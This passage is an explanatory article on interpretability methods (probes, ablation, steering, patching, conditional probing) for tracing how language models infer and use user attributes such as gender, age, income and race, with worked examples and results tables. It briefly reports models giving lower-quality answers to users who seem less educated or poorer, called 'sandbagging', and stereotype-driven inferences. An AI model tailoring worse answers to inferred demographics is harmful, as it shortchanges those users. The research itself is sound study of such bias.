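# Mechanistic interpretability methods for tracing where a language model stores and uses information about its user

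## What it means for a model to hold information about its user

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude can infer a user's age, gender, education, income, country or native language from ordinary conversation, and they often adapt their answers accordingly. Some interpretability researchers look for this information inside the model and try to determine whether it affects what the model writes.

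Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower in one message and in the next asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. The user never said where they live or what currency they use, so something in the model's computation led from a landmark to a currency. There are at least two ways this could have happened. The model may have represented the user as a person in France and picked that person's currency. Or the words "Eiffel Tower" may simply have made French-sounding continuations more likely, "euro" among them, with no representation of a person anywhere in between. Both routes end in the same answer, and nobody can tell them apart by reading the transcript. (The user may also be a tourist from Toronto, in which case the answer is unhelpful either way.)

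### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost every current chat model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token, and in a real model it has thousands of entries.

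A layer does not replace the vector that comes in. It adds to it. The running total at each token is the residual stream, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe as the central highway of the network. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \quad \text{where} \quad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

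Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each component contributed to it. The researcher can also add or subtract a vector partway through the model and see how the output changes.

"Attn" stands for the layer's attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It weights each earlier token by its relevance at that point, transforms each token's vector, scales it by the weight, and adds the results to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token separately. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a lookup memory in which one weight matrix responds to patterns in the incoming vector and a second adds the content that goes with them. In the exchange-rate example, one possible route is that an MLP block at the token "Tower" adds something like "Paris" and "France" to the stream there,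 and an attention head in a later layer copies that to the end of the question, where the model has to produce a currency.

A language model can hold information in its weights or in its activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every user and hold general knowledge, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model computes new activations in each conversation. Unless the user appeared in the training data, information such as "this user is probably in France" can only be in the activations. Memory features in chat products usually insert saved notes into the conversation as text, so that information also reaches the model as tokens.

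The word "store" is imprecise here because a model does not need to keep a running summary of its user. Its attention heads can still draw on the activations at earlier tokens many messages later. The model could therefore leave a clue about the user where it occurred and retrieve it only when a question calls for it.

### Stated and implied attributes

A user attribute is a property of the person talking to the model, such as age or income. A stated attribute appears outright in the conversation or in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. An implied attribute is never stated, so the model can only infer it from cues such as a word, a topic, a habit of style or a passing detail.

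Mixing stated and inferred information makes a model look better at inference than it is. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) had a model extract personal attributes from 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic and socioeconomic attributes, compared with 74.6% of mental-health attributes, because the simulated user tended to state age, sex or marital status plainly when it came up at all.

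The best-known early measurement of inference from ordinary text separates the two a little better. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 public Reddit profiles, labelled eight attributes by hand, including location, age, sex and income, and asked nine language models to guess them. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the label on its first guess 85.5% of the time, while the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 did so 51% of the time. In one example, someone wrote about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

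Staab and colleagues also rated how hard each label was for a human reader to infer, from 1 to 5, and ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that blanked out details such as places, ages, dates and organisations. At level 1, where the text tends to state the attribute, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. At level 3, where a reader has to reason from cues, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. At level 5 it fell even less, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13, so the difference is probably a single label. Level 4 is an exception, with a drop of 31.6 points, because its labels often depend on a name that a person would look up, such as a local event, and the anonymiser removes names. On the whole, removing these details lowers accuracy far more for stated attributes than for implied ones.

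### What the user is and what the model takes the user to be

Human readers supplied the labels in that experiment, and Staab and colleagues scored the models only where those readers felt at least "quite certain". The 85.5% figure is therefore the rate at which the models agreed with careful readers, on attributes those readers could infer. A user's true attributes may differ from these labels, and a researcher usually has to ask the user to learn them.

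In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories and self-reported demographics of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users disclosed their demographics, then had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They report weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the model's guesses are right with how many members of each group it finds.

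| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country figure is a somewhat doubtful measure of implied attributes. The filter looked for declarations of age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, and Zaman and Garimella describe using place-name detection for a separate audit, so messages that named a city could have stayed in the data. Many Brazilians can also be identified because they write in Portuguese. For age, the language model barely beat the conventional classifier.

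The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. Its written explanations follow a few stereotypes: technical questions suggest a man, fluent English suggests an American, and contemporary interests suggest someone young. So when a woman asks about Linux, the model may well infer that she is a man.

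"Belief" here means the attribute value reflected in the model's activations or answers, and implies nothing about experience. An elicited belief is the value the model gives when asked directly about the user. A revealed belief is the value implied by its answers to indirect follow-up questions, and the two may differ. The distinction between truth and belief matters for interpretability because a detector trained on survey answers learns to predict the user's actual attributes, while one trained on the model's own guesses learns to predict the model's beliefs. If the model takes a woman for a man and answers accordingly, a detector that correctly reports "female" has not identified what led to the answer.

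### From inferring to adapting

In both of those experiments, the researchers told the model to profile someone, so the results don't show that it does so without being told to, such as while helping with a spreadsheet. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) tested for this spontaneous profiling. The paper defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring the response to it. Its stock example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, whereas "colour" would make black and white more likely.

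Jin and colleagues wrote each question twice, with the same meaning but different cues, and compared the answers. On 1,650 questions in American and British versions, all seven models gave significantly different answers. A second test asked for essays in response to prompts in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language learners, and scored the essays for quality. They conclude that only Alpaca, a small early chat model, treated the groups differently. That seems too generous to the other models, because all of them except the smallest Llama 2 have at least one comparison with a listed p-value below the corrected threshold of 0.017. Their gaps are much smaller than Alpaca's, though (at most 0.32 points on the essay scale, against 1.11).

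Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that five models shift their recommendations in response to demographic cues even when the user states no identity. It is less clear how much of this shift is a response to the person, because *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that a conversation's topic affects answers far more than the user's demographic group does.

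Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not isolate the background that the model infers. They judged that finding this variable inside the model and changing it was beyond the interpretability research of the time, so they changed the text instead. This changes the words as well as whatever the model infers about the writer. "Colour" might lead to "black and white" because the model infers a British user, or it might do so without that inference. They add that the model may infer a different background from the one they intended, and that it may identify a background without using it.

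### Reading, locating and using

Researchers have since tried the direct approach, and their experiments address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether researchers can read the attribute from the model's activations, which layers, token positions and components contain it, and whether the model uses it to produce its answers.

Researchers usually read information about the user with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from the model's activations. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. High accuracy on new conversations means that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but it is little evidence of where the information came from. In a colloquium talk on chatbots' internal models of their users, Viegas (2024) gave the example of a probe that classifies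 the writer of "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, and asked whether such a probe detects attributes of users or merely of their words. Someone who writes that their boss owns a Rolls-Royce uses the same brand name without implying that they are wealthy themselves. One check is to compare the probe with a text baseline, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the words alone. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has inferred anything.

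The layer where a probe reads a user attribute most accurately may not be the layer where changing the activations most alters the model's answer. The same information can also be stored in several places at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a component with a strong effect may still be only a small part of the mechanism.

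Use is the hardest of these to establish, and reading information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe cannot distinguish this from information the model does use, because the probe's only input is the activation. The term user model therefore refers only to whatever inside the language model both represents its user and affects its answers. A probe can provide evidence of the representation, but establishing its effect on answers requires an intervention.

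### A worked example

Take an activation with three entries instead of thousands, $h = (2, 1, 0)$, and suppose that a researcher has trained a probe to detect whether the user lives in a country that uses the euro. The probe's weights form the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. To keep things simple, the probe has no added constant. Its score is the dot product

$$h \cdot w = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 2.0.$$

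Positive scores mean "euro country" and negative scores mean "elsewhere". If the probe turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, a score of 2.0 gives "euro country" a probability of about 88%.

Directional ablation removes the component of the activation along $w$. The researcher subtracts $w$ multiplied by the score:

$$h - (h \cdot w)\,w = (2, 1, 0) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 0).$$

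The new score is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, or a probability of 50%. The probe now has nothing to go on.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. Adding $-3w$ to the original activation gives $(0.2, -1.4, 0)$, with a score of $0.12 - 1.12 = -1$, or about 27%. Ablation removes the information, while steering by a large enough negative amount replaces it with the opposite. If the model then quotes a different currency, that is evidence that it uses something along this direction.

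But it may not. Suppose the currency depends only on the component that the later layers read along another direction, $u = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, which is at right angles to $w$.

| Activation | Score along $w$ (the probe) | Score along $u$ (the later layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After ablation: (0.8, -0.6, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| After steering by $-3w$: (0.2, -1.4, 0) | -1.0 | 1.0 |

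Even if the probe were right about every user, the model's answer would not change, because no later computation in the model depends on $w$. The probe's accuracy does not measure this dependence.

Interventions can also mislead. If the answer stays the same after ablation, the model may have a second copy of the information along another direction or at another token, and Barez and colleagues caution against treating an unchanged answer as proof that the information was unused. If the answer changes, the direction may have encoded more than the attribute. A vector that shifts "euro country" might also shift "travel" or "formal register", and strong steering can push activations into a range that never occurs in normal conversation.

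Activation patching avoids that last problem by using activations from real runs. A researcher runs the model on two conversations, say one mentioning the Eiffel Tower and one mentioning Tokyo Tower, and copies the activations at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second. If the model's answer in the second run shifts from yen towards euros, the copied activations contain something the model uses.

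The method works best when the two conversations differ in only one place. This is easy to arrange when the user states the attribute, since "I live in France" and "I live in Japan" differ by a single word. Implied attributes are harder because the evidence for a user's age or gender may be spread over the topics, phrasing and spelling of forty messages, and a second conversation that differs in all of these will also differ in much besides the user's age or gender.

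## Linear probes for age, gender, education and income in Llama 2

Linear probes are easier to apply to implied attributes than activation patching is, because they require many labelled conversations but no matched pairs. Few researchers have thousands of conversations from people whose age and income they know. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues at Harvard therefore had language models play the users. The team trained probes on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, then built a dashboard that shows people what the chatbot appears to assume about them.

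Part of the motivation came from ChatGPT's behavior in Portuguese, where adjectives agree with the gender of the person they describe. In their October 2024 colloquium talk, Viégas and Wattenberg showed a chat in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Chen and colleagues also worried about "sandbagging", where a model gives worse answers to users who seem less educated.

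### The conversations and the probes

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat generated the conversations, each with a simulated user who had one assigned attribute. For age, the user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. Gender had two values, and education had three, from some schooling to college. Socioeconomic status, the experiment's closest measure to income, was lower, middle or upper. Each attribute had 2,900 to 4,500 conversations. According to the group's follow-up paper, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the data originally included non-binary users, but the group removed them because the generated conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation, among other problems.

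Each conversation's label is the role assigned in the prompt, not a real person's attribute or the model's inference about the user. Many prompts also contained an instruction to make the attribute apparent, so the conversations include both stated and strongly hinted attributes.

Each value of an attribute has its own probe at each layer, and the value whose probe gives the highest probability is the prediction.

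Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on activations at different tokens. For the reading probes, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of the conversation and used the activation at the last word. For the control probes, they added nothing and used the activation at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replies. On held-out conversations, accuracy ranged from 94% to 98% for the reading probes and from 91% to 96% for the control probes, depending on the attribute.

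The lower figures, from probes at the end of an ordinary message, are arguably more interesting. The added sentence prompts the model to guess, so a reading probe may pick up an answer that the model computes only because of that prompt. A single vector at the end of an ordinary message still separates the groups well without it, so the model already contains information that correlates with the attribute when it begins its answer.

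Probe accuracy rises with depth. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds up a representation of the user instead of passing along obvious cues in the text, but accuracy would rise in either case. In every conversation about age, the reading probe is applied to the same word, "is". Before the first layer, the vector for that word is identical for all users, so no probe could do better than chance. Accuracy has to rise from there as attention heads copy in material from earlier tokens, whether that material is an inference about the user or just traces of words like "homework" and "pension".

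The probes also work to some extent on text by real people. On Reddit comments, the reading probes were 85% accurate and the control probes 70%. The 2025 follow-up reports 89.5% accuracy in predicting the self-reported gender of Reddit users, again using probes trained only on synthetic conversations. Testing a text classifier with the same training on the same comments would provide a useful baseline.

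### The dashboard

The dashboard displays the probes' current estimates beside the chat. If a user overrides an estimate, the system steers the model towards the value they choose. The nineteen people who tried it liked seeing the estimates and being able to change them, and several looked for biased answers and found some. In the talk, Viégas and Wattenberg report that five participants felt some discomfort. One said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

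The study provides evidence about how people react to such a display, but little about whether the display accurately reflects the model. Participants would have seen much the same estimates if a text classifier had produced them. A text classifier could not have supported the override, however, because it provides nothing to steer the model with.

### Rich users and rich words

The Rolls-Royce question from the same talk is whether the socioeconomic probe detects a wealthy user or just words associated with wealth. Viégas and Wattenberg tested this with pairs of sentences such as "I have a Kia car" and "George told me his friend has a Kia car", using car brands that ranged from cheap to expensive. If the probe responds only to the brand, its estimate should rise with the price in both versions. If it responds to the user, the estimate should rise mainly when the user owns the car. They took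 the results as support for a user model.

This is a good test because a classifier that only adds up scores for words and short phrases would fail it. Such a classifier can score "I have" differently from "his friend has", but changing Kia to Rolls-Royce changes the total by the same amount in both sentences. To respond to the brand only when the user owns the car, the model has to combine information about the brand and the owner. A third version, "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", is harder to interpret because a parent's wealth is evidence about the user's.

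Replications on smaller models have had more mixed results. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes age probes for Llama 3.2 3B trained on 600 of the released conversations. The message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activates the child probe, and a request for fun things to do in retirement activates the older-adult probe. The author removed words and found that nouns typical of an age group drove the result. A commenter warned that both the conversation topic and the added sentence might be revealing the age group.

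One of the post's test conversations, however, suggests that the probe tracks the speaker rather than the topic. A child asks about dinosaurs, then says that his mother is taking over the computer. She introduces herself and asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old. The topic is still dinosaurs, but the probe moved to "adult" at once in the announced child-to-adult switches that the author examined closely. The word "mother" may have contributed to the shift, since it is itself associated with adults.

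The results for gender are less encouraging. *What gives you away*, another LessWrong post, retrained the probes on Llama 3.2 3B and changed one feature of a message at a time. For a neutral question, the gender probe gives a 0.94 probability of male. Adding "As a dad of three" raises this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowers it to 0.5. These shifts are equal in log-odds (2.75 each way), so the 0.5 reflects the strong male default. But "My husband and I" gives 0.97, slightly higher than the neutral question. Most people who write that phrase are women, so a probe that tracked the user's gender should have moved the other way. One commenter suggested that the word "husband" pulls the estimate towards male whoever it describes. The author notes that these are single phrases with small differences, and reports that separate checks tied all the probes except the one for mood to the user.

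### Comparing the probes with the text

None of these tests measures how much of the original 94% to 98% accuracy the words alone could explain. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures this for the four user attributes in a reanalysis of several well-known probing results.

Garg compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already makes possible. For conversations, that is the text baseline. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

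$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a text baseline correctly predicts an attribute for 90% of users, the best possible accuracy is 98%, and a probe reaches 94%. Then $U = (0.94 - 0.90)/(0.98 - 0.90) = 0.5$, so the probe closes half the gap between the baseline and the best possible accuracy. A score of 0 means the probe matches the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse.

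Garg trained the text baseline on the released conversations with the same labels. It was a linear classifier that used no language model, only the frequencies of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, with less weight on common ones.

| Attribute | Chance | Text baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | $U$, reading | $U$, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
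| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | -0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | -0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | -0.24 | -1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | -0.43 |

A baseline that counts words and letters predicts the attributes about as well as the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model do. Every reading probe scores within the baseline's 95% interval, and every control probe scores below the baseline. Using only the user's side of the conversation gives nearly the same result (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the simulated users wrote, not in the chatbot's replies.

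The $U$ columns adapt a measure that Garg defines with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a numerical quantity that a predictor explains. Age brackets and genders are categories, so the calculation here uses accuracy instead, with the ceiling set to 1 because there was no way to estimate it. It also uses floors with more decimal places than the table shows, so age has a $U$ of 0.11 even though both accuracies round to 0.98. The published values imply a floor of about 0.978 for age.

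With so little headroom, tiny differences produce large values of $U$. If the true floor for age were 0.97, at the bottom of its interval, the reading probe would have a $U$ of 0.33. If it were 0.99, $U$ would be -1. Garg tested on a fifth of the conversations for each attribute, at most 900, so the headroom for age corresponds to about 20 conversations. Garg recommends comparing the raw accuracies instead, which seems right, though this comparison is also slightly inexact because the probe scores come from the original paper and the baselines from a new split of the data.

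### When another model writes the conversations

Garg also trained the text baseline on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama 2 Chat. The released data have no Llama 2 conversations for education, so this test covers only age, gender and income.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 only | Llama 2 only | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
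| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Garg concludes that the baseline partly learns the style of the model that wrote the text rather than the attribute itself. This is convincing for socioeconomic status, where the baseline reaches 0.97 on Llama 2 conversations when trained on them but only 0.90 when trained on GPT-3.5 conversations. It is not convincing for gender, because even a baseline trained and tested on Llama 2 conversations reaches only 0.77. Nearly all of the drop from 0.95 to 0.76 therefore reflects conversations whose wording contains less information about gender.

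These conversations are therefore more useful for testing whether the model infers anything. With a text baseline of 0.76, a probe score of 0.94 would be hard to explain by wording. Garg reports no probe scores for this split, but gives a comparable result from research on whether models represent the truth of a statement. A text baseline trained on comparisons between numbers was right about Spanish–English translations 49% of the time, which is chance, while published probes with the same training were right 97% of the time. The wording learned from number comparisons didn't help with translations, so the probes must have been using something else.

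The accuracies that Chen and colleagues report cannot establish that Llama 2 has a user model, and Garg is explicit that they don't show it lacks one either. A word counter would score as high on these conversations as a model that formed a detailed picture of each user. When users state an attribute outright, or hint at it so heavily that word counts reveal it, inferring the attribute can add almost nothing to the accuracy. Only conversations with subtler cues can separate the two explanations.

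Such conversations may also produce different activations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes trained on cues researchers had inserted did not carry over to beliefs a model formed in natural conversation.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

Researchers who study grammar in language models ran into a similar problem earlier. A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a second task that it can only do by memorising.

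Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same set and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. Because the labels are random, training doesn't teach a language model to represent them, and a probe that predicts them must have learned them word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

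On ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real parts of speech was no better evidence about ELMo, because the network could have scored nearly as high by memorising. This is one reason researchers looking for user attributes usually prefer linear probes.

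Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because the probe can identify the word more easily from that layer. The same caution applies to accuracy-by-layer curves for user attributes.

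Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that random labels are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its label in the control task never changes, so the ideal solution is just to memorise each word's label.

The user-attribute labels were easy to predict from the words, so even a highly selective probe could depend on the word "retirement". Control tasks would not have caught this problem, because they test whether a probe is too powerful, and a linear probe on a single vector probably isn't.

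Conditional probing comes closer to measuring what activations add to a baseline. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can hide real information. Suppose a text classifier gets 90 of 100 conversations right, and an activation probe gets 88 right, including 6 of the 10 that the text classifier misses. Subtraction gives -2, which suggests that the activations add nothing. But a classifier that sees both the text features and the activations could get as many as 96 right, if it learned which to rely on for each conversation.

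Conditional probing measures that gain directly:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, $h$ is the activation, and the brackets mean that the probe receives both. The zeros replace the missing activation. The measure then counts only what the model adds to the baseline, and does not penalize the model for dropping information that the baseline already contains.

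Hewitt and colleagues used the model's input vector for each word as the baseline. In RoBERTa, an early transformer, simply subtracting the baseline score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Using conditional probing, they found that only the part already available from the words themselves fades, while information the model works out from context lasts much deeper into the network.

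The natural baseline for user attributes would be the word and character frequencies that Garg used. Garg ran joint probes of this kind on two other tasks but not on user attributes. A joint probe could well do better there than the raw comparison suggests, because the control probes might be right about some of the users the text baseline gets wrong, even though they score below it overall.

Garg objects that conditional probing measures how much the activations improve a prediction, but not how much improvement was possible. In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies. When the data became noisier, the gain from the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations still supplied about 95% of it. The gain alone would have suggested that the model represented less. The lower accuracy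 on Reddit comments could have a similar cause. Real comments may contain fewer clues about their authors than role-played conversations do, and then no probe could score as high on them.

### What the steering tests add

A probe can read an attribute that the model does not use, so Chen and colleagues also steered the model along the probes' weight vectors while it answered a set of everyday requests. GPT-4 usually judged that the answers now suited the intended kind of user. Steering with the control probes worked better than steering with the reading probes, even though the reading probes were more accurate, so the direction that best predicts an attribute is not necessarily the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

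In one example from the talk, a user in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to "middle", the model recommends flying, with direct or connecting flights on several airlines. With it set to "low", the model responds that there are no direct flights from Boston and lists connections through Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle. The question is the same both times and doesn't mention money. If ordinary conversations shift the model's activations along this direction in the same way, some users are getting worse information because of how they write.

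Changing the model's activations changes its answers, and word counts can't explain that effect. The text baseline therefore doesn't weaken this evidence, even though it can match a probe's accuracy. Garg makes no claim about this, and notes that the normalized score does not test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes.

In the training conversations, wealthy users also talked about expensive things and children also talked about dinosaurs, so the directions may combine information about the user with information about the topic. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* projected its age directions onto the model's vocabulary and found words typical of each age group. Adding such a direction could make childish words more likely without changing anything that represents the user as a child. A fairer test would use requests whose topic doesn't match the user's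 attributes. If a user on a tight budget asks what to buy for a millionaire boss, steering towards "upper" should affect the answer differently depending on whether the direction represents the user or expensive things in general.

The 2025 follow-up examines two links separately, the first from the user's words to the probe's estimate and the second from the activations to the answer. It measures the first with probes and by deleting individual words, and the second by steering. Chen and colleagues report that, across 120 requests, steering had the same effects on the answers as giving the model the user's information in the prompt. Suggested items also became gradually more expensive as the researchers increased the representation of socioeconomic status. In their abstract, they call the analysis "delicate" because of confounding variables, and conclude that the user model plays a causal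 role.

The match with stated attributes is the best evidence so far that these directions relate to the user, because a sentence of user information describes a person and not just a topic. This evidence is less direct for implied attributes. Steering shows that moving the model's activations along a direction can change an answer, but not that subtle cues in an ordinary message move them far enough to do so, or that the cues affect the reply this way. To test this directly, researchers could let an implied cue change the answer, then cancel the movement along the probe's direction and see whether the change disappears.

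*What gives you away* tested this with a user's request for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The gender probe's score for "male" was 0.88. Adding one emoji changed the result to "female" at 0.90, and the answer talked more about anxiety and reassurance. When the activations were steered back towards "male" with the emoji still in place, the talk of anxiety went away. This is consistent with the model inferring from the emoji that the user was a woman and adjusting its advice. But it is a single example, and the steering raised the "male" score to 0.998, well above the original 0.88. Steering that strong might have removed the talk of anxiety even if the emoji had introduced it in some other way.

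## Probes tested on stereotyped cues

One emoji in one conversation is weak evidence about cues in general. Chen and colleagues' conversations are also inconclusive, because the language models that played the users mixed outright statements with stereotyped hints. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote the users' messages from templates instead, so they could control when a user states an attribute and when the model has to infer it from stereotypes alone.

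### Conversations built from templates

Neplenbroek and colleagues searched 141 social science articles for foods, drinks and hobbies linked to particular groups, either as a stereotype or as a real preference. They added character traits from an existing test of social bias, for a total of 404 items covering twelve groups. Miso soup is a cue for Asian users, beer for men, going to the mall for teenagers, and being lazy for people on low incomes. They put each item into a template such as "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food", followed by a request for other foods to try. They also put six neutral items, including bread, water and watching movies, into the same templates.

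Each conversation has an introduction and six more rounds. The introduction is either a plain greeting or a statement of one attribute, such as "I am a 16-year-old". Later messages mention neutral items, items linked to one group, or items that clash with the stated attribute. The team ran 14,000 of these conversations with Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

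They trained the probes only on the introductions, using between 442 and 1,282 per attribute. Each introduction was followed by the words "I think the race of this user is" (or age, gender or socioeconomic status). Plain greetings were labeled "no information", so the probes didn't have to assign every user to a group. Accuracy reached 100% before the later half of the layers, which is unsurprising because an introduction like "I am a Black woman" contains the answer. The more informative test is what these probes predict after six rounds of conversation about food and hobbies in which the user never names a group.

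The team also measured the model's beliefs without a probe. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to each group's name as the next word after the same closing sentence. They asked the model directly ("What is my race?") to get an elicited belief. To get a revealed belief, they asked five indirect questions per attribute, such as a request for a story about the user attending a festival from their culture, and counted the groups named in the answers.

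### Which cues moved the probes and the answers

The table shows how often the probe predicted the cued group, and how often answers to the indirect questions named only that group. In each cell, the first percentage comes from conversations with neutral items and the second from conversations with stereotyped items. No user stated an attribute.

| Cued group | Gemma, probe | Gemma, answers | Llama, probe | Llama, answers |
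|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7 → 99 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 25 | 2 → 26 |
| Black | 28 → 87 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 13 | 7 → 16 |
| Hispanic | 0 → 89 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 34 |
| White | 8 → 26 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Female | 36 → 93 | 20 → 40 | 0 → 20 | 18 → 21 |
| Male | 61 → 72 | 20 → 35 | 0 → 11 | 8 → 8 |

Racial cues shift the output of Gemma's probe a great deal but barely change Gemma's answers. They shift Llama's probe much less, yet Llama's answers name the cued group far more often. With gender cues, Gemma's answers are the ones that change. The size of a probe's shift is therefore a poor guide to how much a cue will affect what the model writes.

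Some of Gemma's zeros are too low, because the count includes only explicit names of groups and can miss other ways of adapting to the user. For example, Gemma sometimes answered the festival question for Asian users by describing Lunar New Year without mentioning race. Neplenbroek and colleagues sensibly excluded such answers, since a festival full of Korean food might reflect the earlier talk of food rather than an assumption about the user.

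The neutral conversations show a problem with the probes themselves. After six rounds about things like bread and water, Gemma's age probe classified every user as a child, and Llama's classified 90% of users that way. Gemma's gender probe predicted "male" or "female" in 96% of neutral conversations, although the right answer was always "no information". A probe trained on one-line introductions apparently doesn't work reliably at the end of a longer conversation. The jump from 7% to 99% for Asian cues is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the rise from 61% to 72% for men is much harder to interpret.

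Most of the cues barely affected OLMo's probes. The probes never predicted "female" after stereotypically female topics, yet the share of conversations in which "female" was OLMo's most probable next word rose from 16% to 74%. The activations evidently contained information about gender that the probes did not detect.

When asked directly, the models named the cued group at most 2.4% of the time. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also reports low rates for models asked to classify users as Black, White or unknown. When cues suggested the user was Black, Llama 3.1 answered "Black" 14.5% of the time if the cue was dialect and 4.7% to 11.2% of the time if it was a name. With cues from the earlier conversation, no model reached 2%.

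### When the user states a different identity

In the clashing conversations, a user might say "I am a Black man" and then talk about stereotypically Hispanic food and hobbies. A model that keeps track of its user should hold on to the statement, because liking tacos is very weak evidence against it. These four cases show what happened by the end, in percentages of conversations or answers:

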